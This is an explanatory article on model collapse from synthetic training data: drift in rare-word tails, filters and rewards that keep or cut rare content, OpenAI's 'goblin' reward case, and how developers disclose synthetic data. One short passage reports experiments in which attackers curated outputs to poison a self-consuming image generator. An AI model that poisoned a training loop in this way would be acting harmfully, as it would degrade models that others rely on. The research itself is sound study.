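A toy learner shows how synthetic data can change a scaling law, the rate at which error falls as data increase. Suppose the learner knows only the words it has seen, and its error is the share of real text made up of words it hasn't seen. For a million-word vocabulary that follows Zipf's law, this error is 15% after a million words of human text, 2.6% after ten million and about 0.001% after 100 million. If the developer has only a million human words and generates the rest with a model fitted to them, the error stays at 15% however much text the model generates. The synthetic text doesn't make this learner worse, but it never contains the missing words, which are the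 tail. The systems that Dohmatob and colleagues analysed included simplified token generators similar in spirit to this one.

*Context Collapse* reports that they also proved a harsher result, "strong model collapse", in which a synthetic share as small as 0.1% can stop a model from improving as data are added, and larger models can make the problem worse. Barzilai and Shamir explain that this setting has no loop. A single training set contains some examples labelled by a model that differs from the truth, and that model's errors do not average out.

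Even a tiny share of faulty data can matter when estimating an average. Suppose 0.1% of the data come from a source whose average is wrong by one standard deviation. The estimate will then be wrong by 0.001 standard deviations even with unlimited data. The random error falls to that level at a million samples, and beyond that more data from the same mixture hardly help. If the faulty source were wrong by only a tenth of a standard deviation, the limit would not matter until about 100 million samples. How much that 0.1% matters therefore depends on how good the synthetic data are and how accurate the developer needs the model to be.

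This limit is compatible with the guarantees for accumulation. In the example, the average error never exceeds a small fixed amount, so the loss is bounded, but the error also stops falling. The bound is some reassurance that future models won't become useless, but a company that plans to spend ten times as much on data has reason to worry that the extra data won't reduce the error.

Accumulation without new human data has a similar limit. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* notes that accumulating synthetic data gives a worse final model than training on the real data alone. In the list of items, accumulation makes the result worse by a factor of 1.64 with no offsetting benefit, since the synthetic samples contain no information about the world that the first batch lacked.

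Kanabar and Gastpar (2025), in *Model non-collapse*, examined loops that receive fresh human samples without labels identifying them. If the human share stays above some fixed level, the error falls at the same rate as it would with labels. If the share shrinks towards zero, the rate gets worse. Each generation's useful sample size is then proportional to the number of samples times the square of the human share. A batch of a million samples with a 1% human share contains 10,000 human samples, but without labels its useful size is on the order of 100.

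The square appears because mixing shrinks the effect of the model's error on the data without reducing the random variation. When 1% of the names are human, a one-point error in the model's frequency for Smith shifts the frequency in the mixed data by only 0.01 points, but the random variation from a million names is still there. In one of the paper's scenarios, the number of human samples per generation grows in proportion to t while the total grows in proportion to t². The error then falls as 1/t² if the samples are labeled as human or model-generated, but only as 1/t if they aren't. Kanabar and Gastpar caution that their results don't directly apply to practical settings.

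### What the guarantees leave open about the tail

Nearly all of these proofs bound an average over the whole distribution, such as test loss or the total difference between two sets of probabilities. For example, Kanabar and Gastpar's upper bound on the total difference is about √(k/N) for a vocabulary of k words and a useful sample size of N. With a million words and N at 100 million, the bound is 0.1.

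Suppose a model lost the rarest words that together make up 5% of the text and gave their probability to the remaining words. The differences would sum to exactly 0.1, with 0.05 from the lost words and 0.05 from the others. Under Zipf's law, about 513,000 words make up that 5%, so a model could lose more than half of its vocabulary and still satisfy the bound.

Rare names would not necessarily be lost. The estimators that Kanabar and Gastpar analyse do not remove words systematically, and the calculation for a single item shows that a fresh share of human data brings rare names back. But the proof that a loop's average error is bounded does not by itself show that rare names survive. Barzilai and Shamir's theorem has the same limitation, because its condition that no probability is exactly zero still allows a rare item's probability to become too small to matter.

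### Can a single human data point prevent collapse?

A study published in *Physical Review Letters* in May 2026 found that, in the models it examined, adding one human-made data point to otherwise synthetic training data can prevent model collapse. Live Science reported this result, and Caswell (2026), in *The internet is full of AI slop*, similarly reported that even tiny amounts of human data may be enough, but the finding is much narrower than the headlines suggest.

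Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi's *Lost in Retraining*, which first appeared as a preprint in 2025, analyzes exponential families that are repeatedly refitted. Each generation is fitted to M samples from the current model and m samples from an outside source, such as the original distribution. With no outside data, the loop always ends in a state with little or no variety. With even one outside sample per generation, it can avoid this and settle into a steady pattern of fluctuation, however large M is. Each generation needs its own outside sample, so adding one human document to a single training run would not be enough.

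One human sample per generation matters even among a million, because its effect is about as large as the random error from refitting. With M samples per generation, each refit moves the model by a random amount with a variance of about 1/M, and the one human sample closes about 1/M of the gap between the model and the truth. Over M generations, each effect adds up to about 1. Increasing M weakens both equally, so their relative size stays the same.

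In one simulation, researchers trained a model of ten binary variables on 50 samples of its own output and one outside sample in each generation. The model did not collapse over ten million generations, and its fluctuations closely matched their formula.

The fluctuations are very large. In the surname example, setting g to m/M makes the variance of a name's frequency about q(1 − q)/(2m + 1), which does not depend on M. With one human name per generation, this is a third of the variance in a fully collapsed loop, where every name ends at either 0% or 100%. The standard diversity measure would average 0.35, two thirds of its original value of 0.52, so by that measure the loop has clearly not collapsed.

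Rare names do much worse. With one human name per generation and a very large M, the frequency of Quennell would be below 0.01% in about 72% of generations, although its true frequency is 2%. It would occasionally become very common, so its long-run average would still be 2%. Keeping the typical error in its frequency to 50% of the true value would take about 100 human names per generation, and a one-in-a-million name would again need about two million.

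The same holds for the model as a whole. When errors are small, the formula by Jangjoo and colleagues implies that m outside samples per generation give a model about as accurate as one fitted once to 2m human samples. For a model with 1,000 parameters, limiting the average excess test loss to 0.01 takes about 25,000 outside samples in every generation. A single outside sample per generation prevents the loop from getting permanently stuck but doesn't keep the model accurate.

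The researchers found that a prior, which is a built-in preference for some parameter values over others, can also prevent collapse in certain models, but not in all of them. In their analysis of the Poisson distribution, which describes how often a rare event occurs, a loop without outside data ends with the event never occurring, even with a prior. An outside sample prevents this because the event can always return from the original data.

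Large language models differ from these models in ways that the proof does not cover. Jangjoo and colleagues acknowledge that such models have far more parameters than classical statistics assumes, and their derivation requires the data to determine every parameter. It also assumes that the samples follow the model's own probabilities, so it does not apply to a loop that uses top-p sampling or a low temperature. Suppose a decoding rule removed the name Quennell from every synthetic sample. If one human name were added per generation, Quennell would return only once in 50 generations on average, as a single copy among a million synthetic names, and would disappear again in the next round.

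## Does filtering the outputs protect the tail or cut it?

Filtering can protect the tail or cut it, depending on whether the filter keeps rare content as often as common content. Developers seldom train on raw model output. They discard much of it using grammar checks, unit tests, scores from another model or human preferences. This selection changes the mix of content in the next training set, and generating more output does not reduce the change.

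### A 10% difference in the keep-rate

An item's keep-rate is the share of its occurrences that pass the filter. If item i has probability pᵢ and keep-rate kᵢ, its share of a large filtered sample is

pᵢkᵢ / (p₁k₁ + p₂k₂ + …)

Dividing by the sum, which is the share of all outputs that pass, makes the new shares add up to 1. If each refit is exact and the filter stays the same, t rounds multiply the ratio of item i's share to item j's by (kᵢ/kⱼ)^t.

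Suppose a model gives three answers to a question: a common correct one, a rare correct one and a fluent wrong one. A filter that scores resemblance to good writing keeps 80% of the common correct answers, 80% of the fluent wrong ones and 72% of the rare correct ones. The rare answer therefore passes 10% less often than the common one. After ten rounds, its frequency relative to the common answer is 0.9^10, or about 35%, of what it was. A filter that tests correctness gives a very different result:

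| Answer | At the start | Ten rounds of scoring resemblance | Ten rounds of testing correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common, correct | 50% | 51.7% | 90.9% |
| Rare, correct | 5% | 1.8% | 9.1% |
| Fluent, wrong | 45% | 46.5% | 0 |

These figures would be the same with a billion samples per round. Sampling drift would only add random variation around them.

Decoding bias always works against text to which the model already assigns low probability, but the rate at which a filter keeps text can depend on any feature of that text. If the resemblance filter had kept the rare answer 10% more often than the others, the rare answer's share would have risen to 12%.

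### Testing answers and scoring their style

A unit test runs a piece of code and compares the result with the expected one. Unusual correct solutions pass just as standard ones do, so the two correct answers in the table keep their original ratio of ten to one. This filter only works where a test exists, and a strict test may still reject a correct answer in an unexpected format. If none of the model's attempts at a question is correct, the question drops out of the training set.

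Amin, Babakniya and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Collapse*, ran loops of this kind with Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, on 7,000 school mathematics problems and 374 Python exercises. In each of five rounds, they fine-tuned the model on its own answers. The table gives the share of training problems that the model solved in a single attempt, and the share it solved at least once in several attempts:

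| | Maths, 1 attempt | Maths, 8 attempts | Python, 1 attempt | Python, 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | 21.0% | 62.6% | 22.7% | 69.8% |
| No filter | 13.9% | 39.3% | 22.7% | 39.6% |
| Correct answers only | 49.7% | 72.8% | 62.6% | 69.0% |
| Correct answers, plus extra help on unsolved problems | 57.4% | 84.3% | 69.0% | 84.0% |

Without a filter, the model's single-attempt score on Python did not change, but the share of problems it could solve in 32 attempts fell by almost half. The model had lost many of the correct solutions it was less likely to produce, and a researcher who checked only single attempts would have missed this loss.

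The correctness filter nearly tripled the single-attempt score on Python but left the 32-attempt score unchanged. It made the model more likely to produce solutions it could already find, but on balance added no new ones. If a model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, 32 attempts have only a 27% chance of producing a correct solution, and the filter can't keep a solution that the model hasn't produced.

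For the last row, the researchers gave the unsolved problems to the original pretrained model, with a fixed budget of extra attempts, and trained on the results, including some wrong answers. Accuracy on new mathematics problems was 44.6%, compared with 37.1% for filtering alone, 15.3% without a filter and 21.9% before the loop. One round of training on human-written solutions gave 36.9%. On new Python exercises, no version of the loop clearly beat the other filtered versions.

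Amin and colleagues also proved that very weak outside help is enough in theory. Their outside source only has to answer a fraction β of any set of questions correctly, and it need not indicate which answers are correct. The argument has three steps:

1. In each round, the source answers some of the remaining unsolved questions correctly.
2. All the outside answers together have a fixed weight in the training data. As fewer questions remain, each new answer counts for more and outweighs the earlier wrong ones.
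3. The model then produces the correct answer often enough for the filter to find it, and the loop keeps adding it to the training data.

With β at 10% and 7,000 questions, the formula guarantees 99% accuracy after about 74 rounds with about 175 attempts per question. The proof assumes that the model fits its data perfectly and that the filter makes no mistakes. The assumption about β is also demanding, because the questions left at the end are the hardest.

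The theorem guarantees only correct answers, so a model that always gave the same correct solution to a given problem would satisfy it. Eight attempts at a problem yield at most eight correct solutions per round. If each problem's solutions formed a separate replacement loop, drift alone would reduce them to a single solution within about 14 rounds on average.

### How accurate a filter has to be

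Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, calculated how good an imperfect filter must be when a model labels examples as belonging to one of two classes. Let p be the share of wrong labels, φ the keep-rate for correct labels and ψ the keep-rate for wrong ones. After filtering, correct labels outnumber wrong ones if (1 − p)φ is greater than pψ, which means that p is below

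1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

With unlimited data, a classifier trained on the labels that survive the filter is as good as possible when the model's error rate p is below a threshold, and learns the exact opposite of the truth when p is above it. Without a filter, the threshold is 50%. A filter that keeps 90% of the correct labels and 30% of the wrong ones raises it to 75%, so a model that is wrong 70% of the time could still supply useful training data.

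The theorem sets one threshold for the whole task, but the same reasoning suggests that a filter can succeed on common content and fail on rare content. Suppose the filter works well on standard English but keeps right and wrong labels at the same rate for a dialect. The dialect's threshold stays at 50%. If the model mislabels 60% of the dialect examples, the next model will learn the wrong labels, and this may barely lower average accuracy.

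Feng and colleagues then trained a small network to compute the eigenvalues of matrices. Its most likely answer was within 1% of the truth in 20.2% of cases. A beam search that kept 50 candidates found an answer that accurate in 60.4% of cases, but the candidate the network rated most probable was that accurate in only 19.2%. The correct answer was often among the less likely candidates, so a filter based on the network's own probabilities would have discarded it.

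New networks were trained on up to 10 million of these answers, 50 times the size of the original training set. Without a filter, the new network was worse than the one that had produced the data. When an exact check filtered the answers, accuracy nearly doubled.

For news summaries, there is no exact check. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on an eighth of a large news dataset and had it summarise every article. They then compared several ways of choosing which summaries to train on:

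- Selecting the summaries that shared the most words with the human-written ones worked best. Training on the top eighth gave a better model than training on all the human summaries.
- Selecting the summaries to which Llama-2 itself gave the lowest perplexity also beat the original model.
- Selecting by the perplexity of Llama-3, which writes better summaries, did about as well as choosing at random.

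The researchers think self-selection helped because it favours examples that are easy to learn. That could raise the average score while removing unusual articles, or accurate summaries that use unusual words. They did not measure what the filters removed.

### Early gains and long-run convergence

In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of using an imperfect filter over many rounds of retraining in linear regression. Their filter, or verifier, accepts a data point if it lies close enough to the verifier's own estimate of the relationship, which they call its knowledge centre.

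Rejecting points far from the centre reduces random error but pulls the model towards the centre. In the short run, the reduction in error can outweigh the pull, so the model improves. In the long run, if the sample size keeps growing, the model converges to the centre even if the truth lies elsewhere, and a stricter verifier only speeds this up.

Suppose the true value is 10, the model starts at 9, the verifier's centre is 10.5, and each round closes a fifth of the gap between the model and that centre. After five rounds the model is at 10.01. A developer who stopped there would report a success, but with more rounds the model moves away from the true value and settles at 10.5.

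Yi and colleagues tested the theory on a small image generator first trained on 500 handwritten digits. Over 40 rounds, another network, the verifier, scored the generated images for realism, and the researchers kept the best 10% for each digit. With a strong verifier, the Fréchet Inception Distance (lower is better) improved to 21.17, close to the 17.56 of a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. With weak verifiers, image quality stopped improving early or declined. Without a verifier, the images became much worse.

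The researchers selected the best images for each digit separately because easily generated digits would otherwise have dominated the training set. They still attribute part of the final gap to the verifier, which disproportionately rejected kinds of image that were harder to generate. Much of the improvement came from human data, since the strong verifier had been trained on all 60,000 real images.

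### Loops that follow people's preferences

People filter model output too, often without intending to. The image generator Midjourney offers four pictures for each request, and the user enlarges a favourite. The public dataset JourneyDB collects these enlarged pictures, so a model trained on it learns from the users' choices. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) models this loop. In its model, a person sees K samples and picks sample x with probability proportional to e^(r(x)), where the reward r(x) represents how much people like x.

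When K is very large, each round multiplies the probability of x by e^r(x) and rescales, so e^r(x) acts as the keep-rate. Selection is weaker when K is smaller. With four pictures to choose from, a rare style whose e^r is 10% lower than the others' loses about 8% of its share per round. After ten rounds it has 45% of its original share, compared with 35% when K is very large.

Ferbach and colleagues proved that if the loop uses only selected samples, all the probability ends up on the highest-reward content, in its original proportions. In theory, a test that rewards every correct answer equally therefore preserves them all. Human preferences rarely produce exact ties, so everything except the favourite eventually disappears.

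They demonstrated this with a generator trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In each round, they generated 50,000 images and kept 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's probability that the image showed an aeroplane, the generator produced almost nothing but aeroplanes after ten rounds. When they instead rewarded the classifier's confidence in any class, the classes still became increasingly unequal, because the classifier was more confident about some than others. When real photographs made up two thirds of the training data, the classes stayed roughly balanced and the average reward still rose.

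Their proof that mixing in real data limits the drift applies only if the selected samples, each chosen from K candidates, make up less than 1/K of the training set, or under 25% when K is four. Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, found the same threshold for loops where the people choosing disagree with one another. Disagreement alone does not preserve variety, because without reference data the loop still converges on the content with the highest average appeal. Very small changes in the rewards can then change which content that is, but mixing in enough reference data makes the outcome stable.

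Some users may deliberately choose bad outputs. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports CIFAR-10 experiments in which an attacker controlled some of the choices. Adding real photographs moved the output back towards the real distribution, but a limited number did not prevent the damage.

### Biased selection under accumulation

Accumulating data protects against sampling drift, but it cannot offset a biased filter. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) studies a bell curve fitted to all the data so far, where each round adds only the samples closest to some target. Every new batch is narrower than the pool, and the original data make up a shrinking share of the pool. The paper proves that the variance goes to zero, whereas without the filter the loop keeps most of it. The variance falls as a power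 law, quickly at first and then slowly. If the exponent were 0.5, for example, about a tenth of the variance would remain after 100 rounds.

Qiao and colleagues are concerned about organisations such as hospitals, which can check synthetic data only against their own patients' data. Such a filter may treat a valid but locally rare case as an error. To test this, they divided real images among ten parties, gave each a skewed share and retrained an image generator on selected samples for ten rounds. On CIFAR-10, the distance from real images was 106 with random selection. Two filters that matched samples to the local images did worse, at 115 and 116, and a clustering method did slightly better, at 102. The local filters beat random selection when each party had a representative share, and also on photographs of faces.

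Combining information from all ten parties into a shared reference, without exchanging images, reduced the distance to between 71 and 85. The accumulated pool contained no real images, so these runs do not show how much damage a biased filter would do to a mixture with plenty of human data.

A filter that learns from the loop's own output can also get worse over time, as all three gene-ranking methods that Zhang and Chen tested did.

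### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

Reinforcement learning on mathematics or code also trains a model on its own outputs, with a program that checks each answer. Ferbach and colleagues show that reinforcement learning closely resembles repeated filtering. Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually maximises the reward r minus a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the starting model. The best solution multiplies each output's starting probability by e^(r/β) and rescales. When K is very large, t rounds of filtering and retraining multiply it by e^(tr), which is the same as setting β = 1/t. Ten rounds of filtering therefore give the same result as one round of reinforcement learning with a penalty weight of 0.1.

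The problems and the checks come from outside the model, so the resampling theorem doesn't describe this process. Suppose the only correct answer to a problem has a probability of 1%. Under pure resampling, it has a 99% chance of eventually disappearing. With a perfect checker, that answer makes up all the training data for the problem as soon as it appears in one sample.

This does not guarantee that the tail survives. Reinforcement learning can still remove rare correct solutions if the reward also favors a certain length or style, or if only a few solutions are kept each round. Training on one kind of task can also change how the model behaves on other tasks.

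### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) describes a case in which selection made rare words more common. It reports that, starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models habitually mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors.

OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. During the investigation, a safety researcher who had come across a few goblins asked colleagues to check for "goblin" and "gremlin" too. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not seem alarming at the time.

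The habit became more noticeable with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that it was concentrated in "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Nerdy instructed the model to be playful and to puncture pretension. It produced only 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, so Nerdy responses contained about 78 times as many goblin mentions on average as other responses did.

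OpenAI used Codex, its coding tool, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained the creature words with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style stood out because it gave higher scores to the outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the datasets examined.

That reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but as creature mentions increased during training with the Nerdy prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. OpenAI concluded that the behaviour had transferred. It also described a feedback loop in which the reward favoured playful answers, some of those contained the creature words, and developers reused model outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which made the words more likely still. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples with goblins and gremlins.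 It also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered examples containing creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had already begun training before the company found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had the Nerdy option. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, that bans talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they are clearly relevant to the request.

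Drift towards the average would have made goblins rarer, since they were already uncommon and decoding rules would have reduced them further. Sampling drift can make a rare word more common by chance, but it doesn't explain why the reward favoured the same words in three quarters of the datasets. The selection did not need to be strong, since a word that passes about 11% more often than its alternatives would rise by 175% in ten rounds. OpenAI's account doesn't show how much of the spread came from reusing outputs and how much from the model generalising the reward. It also reports only relative changes, so we can't tell how common the words became overall.

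The repair also worked by selecting data. Removing training examples that mention goblins corrects the excess, but removing every such text would also remove folklore about them.

### Removing machine-written text

Some filters try to exclude model output altogether. Developers can look for signs of machine writing in web text, or watermark model output with a hidden statistical pattern that a program can recognise later. *Language Generation with Replay* (Racca, Valko and Sanyal, 2026) studies when such methods can work in principle.

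They used a game in which an opponent secretly chooses a language, here simply a set of valid strings, from a known collection. The opponent reveals valid strings one at a time, and the generator must eventually produce only valid strings that it has not seen. Under replay, the opponent may also show the generator its own earlier outputs, mistakes included. Whether replay does any harm depends on what the generator has to guarantee:

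| What the generator must achieve | Effect of replay |
|---|---|
| Succeed after a fixed number of examples, the same for every language | None |
| Succeed after a number of examples that may depend on the language | Can make success impossible, even if the languages can be listed one by one |
| Succeed eventually, with no limit set in advance | None if the languages can be listed one by one; otherwise it can make success impossible |
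| Eventually name a whole language that contains only valid strings | Can make success impossible, even with finitely many languages |

In the first case, the generator can repeat the first example until it has received enough different ones, so its replayed outputs add nothing false. A developer might similarly restrict a model's output to safe text.

The algorithm for the third case, called Witness Protection, records everything it produces and never counts a matching string as evidence, which resembles data cleaning with a perfect watermark. It also avoids producing certain strings that would distinguish one possible language from another, so if one of them appears later, it must be genuine.

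Replay can defeat any generator in the second case, as an example with whole numbers shows. Suppose the language is either all the positive numbers, or the numbers from 1 to 100 together with zero and all the negative numbers. The opponent shows 1 to 100. If the generator is guaranteed to succeed in the first language by then, it must produce new positive numbers, such as 101. The opponent replays these, and the stream looks the same whichever language is correct, because 101 could be a genuine example or the generator's own mistake. The generator must also succeed in the second language once it has seen enough different numbers, and the replays eventually supply enough. From then on, its outputs must be new and belong to both languages, which is impossible because the languages share only 1 to 100, and those have all been shown. The full proof uses an infinite family of such languages, because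 the guarantee could require any number of examples, not just 100.

The results concern a worst-case opponent and a generator that recognises its own outputs exactly. Real web text also contains edited passages and the output of other companies' models, which a developer's own records would miss. The game doesn't require variety, so a generator can win by producing only a narrow selection of valid strings, even if that selection leaves out the tail.

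Filtering out machine text can also remove human text. Suppose a detector wrongly discards 1% of ordinary human writing and 10% of the writing in some dialect. The dialect's share of the data falls by about 9%. If every model trains on newly filtered human documents, the loss stays at 9%, because each document passes through the detector once. The loss compounds only if the next round's text comes from a model trained on the previous round's filtered data.

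## Which assumptions of the resampling argument fail in real training?

The resampling proofs assume six conditions, and none fully holds when developers pretrain a large model. Some nearly hold in narrower settings, such as fine-tuning sets and languages with little human text. It is hard to tell how close they come, because developers describe the kinds of synthetic data they use but seldom the amounts.

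### What developers disclose

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content on a standard form. On it, they report the amount of text only as one of three bands, the highest being more than 10 trillion tokens. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts that model in the highest band. It lists these sources of text:

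- Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages
- pages that OpenAI's own crawler collected between about March 2013 and May 2026
- data from partners, and conversations from products such as ChatGPT
- examples that hired professionals created
- synthetic data from GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and from specialised internal and third-party models

One stated purpose of the specialised models is to add training data in domains, languages, tasks and formats where data are scarce. The summary doesn't give the number of synthetic tokens or the stage of training that used them.

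Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 also reports the highest band. It lists synthetic text alongside code, prose in several languages, and the prompts and preference data from reinforcement learning. For Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic mentions "synthetic data generated by other models", again without an amount. Google's Gemini 3 Pro is in the highest band too, according to *EU AI Act — AI training-data transparency*, a dataset that compares the filings. A developer would tick the same boxes whether 1% or 60% of a model's training text was synthetic.

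California also requires companies to describe their training data. PYMNTS, a business news site, reported that OpenAI's and Anthropic's filings list synthetic data as a category but don't identify any specific dataset.

The AI Accountability Lab, a research group that grades the EU summaries, had found 80 of them by December 2026 and listed 46 models without one. It gave GPT-6 Astra's summary a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, on a scale from A+ to F. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), the lab complains that most providers that use Common Crawl don't say which version. Without the version, outsiders can't estimate how much model-written web text a company trained on.

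Developers of open models publish more about their methods. *It's All Training* (2026), by the company Pleias and several European universities, reports that recent releases from MiniMax, Kimi and NVIDIA rely on some form of synthetic rephrasing. It also describes mid-training, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning in which developers train models on billions of tokens of worked instructions, simulated code runs and records of AI agents completing tasks.

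### Rephrasing and seeded generation

In rephrasing, the simplest form of seeded generation, a model rewrites a human document, such as a web page, as a clear article or a set of questions and answers. The model chooses the wording but takes the facts from the document. *It's All Training* cites work by Maini and colleagues (2024) in which models memorised rewritten text better than exact repetitions.

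Pleias used a more elaborate version to make SYNTH, a public corpus of almost 80 billion synthetic tokens:

1. The team chose 58,698 Wikipedia articles as seeds. About 50,000 came from a list of "vital articles" that Wikipedia's volunteers maintain, and the rest covered law, medicine and chemistry.
2. A model wrote a question about a passage. Random settings controlled six features of the question, including its difficulty, language and style.
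3. A search program found a closely related passage.
4. Another model read the question and both passages, then wrote out its reasoning and an answer.

Each passage went through the process about 100 times. The team also added tasks such as arithmetic, editing and creative writing.

In an unprompted loop, a rare fact gets into the next training set only if the model happens to produce it. With seeding, the fact is already in the model's input. If a fact has a 5% chance of getting into any one question and answer, the chance that 100 independent attempts all miss it is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. But more attempts don't help if the model always skips that sort of fact.

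The choice of seeds then determines which information survives. SYNTH's pipeline used every section of the 10,000 most important articles on the vital list but only the opening summary of the other 40,000. It left out most villages, as well as details that appear only in the later sections of those 40,000 articles. Because an editor's list determined these omissions, a larger sample cannot correct them.

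Seeding preserves variety in wording less well than it preserves facts. When the Pleias team prompted one large model with rotating instructions, the model wrote questions in a narrow range of phrasings and formats. The team addressed this with random settings and a model fine-tuned to write questions. Only about 20% of SYNTH is in languages other than English, and most of that is in a few European languages.

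It also matters whether developers rewrite the original human document each time or the previous rewrite. Suppose a rewrite keeps 95% of the rare facts in its source. After ten generations, about 60% remain if each generation rewrites the previous one, compared with 95% if each starts from the original.

### The six assumptions in practice

| Condition in the proofs | What developers do | Effect on the tail | Where the condition nearly holds |
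|---|---|---|---|
| Each model learns only from its predecessor's samples | They also use human text and other models' output | Can restore content that one model lacks | Fine-tuning on answers from the developer's own earlier models |
| New samples replace all earlier data | They keep old human text and add to it | Lost items can return | Languages and subjects where most of the text is synthetic |
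| Samples come from the model alone | They start from documents, questions and tasks | Protects facts in the seeds, and wording less | Open-ended requests, such as "write a story" |
| The sample size is constant | They have used more data for each new model | Slows sampling drift but not decoding bias | Fine-tuning sets of a fixed size |
| Refitting reproduces the sample exactly | They train neural networks, which generalise and forget | Can go either way | Many passes over a small dataset |
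| Nothing selects among the outputs | They use filters, judges and rewards | Can go either way | Websites that publish raw model output |

OpenAI names three models as sources of synthetic data, and all three are predecessors of GPT-6 Astra, so part of the loop in the proofs exists. But OpenAI also states that Astra is not a fine-tuned version of an earlier model, and Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no frontier model that began from its predecessor's weights. The weights therefore don't carry rare knowledge from one model to the next. Each model has to learn it from its training data, which in pretraining include a great deal of human text.

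**Old data.** Schaeffer and colleagues point out that nobody deletes the internet after training a model, and that the leading companies have already collected large amounts of human text. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* checked the published documents for the Llama, GPT and Phi families. These documents suggest that developers reuse earlier data and add newer web text, although those published after 2023 give few details.

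Developers do lose some human data. *AI Cannibalism Can Be Good*, an essay by the independent AI writer Gwern Branwen, reports that OpenAI says it deleted the original GPT-3 training sets to avoid lawsuits over books. *It's All Training* also mentions removals for copyright reasons and site owners who block crawlers.

Scarce material is likely the larger exception, because developers generate data where human data run short. Suppose a language has 5 million tokens of human text and a developer adds 45 million synthetic ones, so that 90% of the data in that language is synthetic. If each new model generated the synthetic part without using human text as seeds, and decoding cut a rare word's frequency by 10% each time, the word would settle at about half its original frequency. An average over a 10-trillion-token corpus would not show the loss, because the language's data would make up only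 0.0005% of it.

**Sample size.** Schaeffer and colleagues report that Meta trained Llama 1 on 1.4 trillion tokens, Llama 2 on 2 trillion and Llama 3 on 15 trillion, nearly an elevenfold increase from the first model to the third. The quadratic schedule, which keeps the total error from drift bounded, would need a ninefold increase. Growth like this can't continue for long, because the estimate they cite for all public text, a quadrillion tokens, is about 67 times the Llama 3 figure, or six more doublings.

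The resampling argument assumes that a surname missing from the sample gets zero probability when the model is refitted. A neural network builds names out of word pieces, so it always gives a surname like Quennell some probability. This doesn't restore lost facts, since a model may be able to spell a village's name but contain no information about the place.

Networks also lose some of the information in their training data. *It's All Training* cites an estimate by Morris and colleagues that GPT-type models can memorise about 3.6 bits per weight. At that rate, a model with a trillion weights could store 0.36 bits for each token of a 10-trillion-token corpus. Text on which a model has a perplexity of 10 carries about 3.3 bits per token, so the model must lose most of the detail even if people wrote the whole corpus. In experiments by Allen-Zhu and Li, mixing seven parts of junk with one part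 of useful text cut a model's capacity for the useful knowledge by a factor of 20. Low-quality synthetic text could therefore displace rare facts in a single round of training.

**Selection.** Filters and rewards act on most synthetic training data, and they can make rare content more common as well as less, as in the goblin case. Users also filter text before it reaches the web. Yarin Gal of Oxford University, a co-author of the *Nature* paper, told the computing magazine Communications of the ACM that people discard chatbot answers that are false or make no sense.

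### Loops among several models

The web contains text from many models, so a model trained on it learns from its competitors' output as well as its predecessors'. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* tested this with three copies of OPT-350m. The researchers first fine-tuned one copy on general science questions, one on school mathematics and one on school science. Then, in each of 15 generations, they trained every model on 12,500 examples drawn from its own question set, a public collection of books and a pool of text generated by all three models.

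Without the pool, a model's loss on another model's subject was about 3, compared with 2 for the specialist in that subject. When half of the training data came from the pool, its loss fell to about 2 as well. Some knowledge had passed from one model to another through generated text, although the models wrote that text from human-written questions, which may have carried part of that knowledge. The models also became more alike, with similar losses on each task.

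The paper shows mathematically how sharing can recover missing content, using linear regression in which no developer's private data are enough to determine the whole relationship. In one example with 15 unknown quantities, each of four developers has private data that can determine only five. Each model's average error can still shrink to zero, because the shared synthetic data carry information from the other developers' human data. In the simulations, training with a small or moderate proportion of synthetic data made the models more accurate than they were at the start, but the error grew without limit when they trained only on synthetic data.

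Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, compared training one model on all the data with training several models on separate parts of it. They divided about 0.8 million tokens of WikiText-2 among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of OPT-125m, and did the same with GPT-2. In each of ten rounds, the copies continued passages of the original text using beam search. The researchers then pooled the output, shuffled it, and divided it equally among the copies for the next round.

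A single model did best in the first few rounds, but then its perplexity rose quickly. Groups of four had the lowest average perplexity over all ten rounds. Groups of 16 started with high perplexity but improved. A larger model or more data made a single model's decline worse. Using several models still helped when 10% of each training set was real text, and at temperatures from 0.5 to 2.

Hodel and West think that dissimilar models correct each other's errors. Another possible explanation is that each copy in a group of 16 trained on only a sixteenth of the text in each round, so it had fewer chances to move away from what it learned in pretraining. The two explanations are hard to separate because the design keeps the total amount of data fixed.

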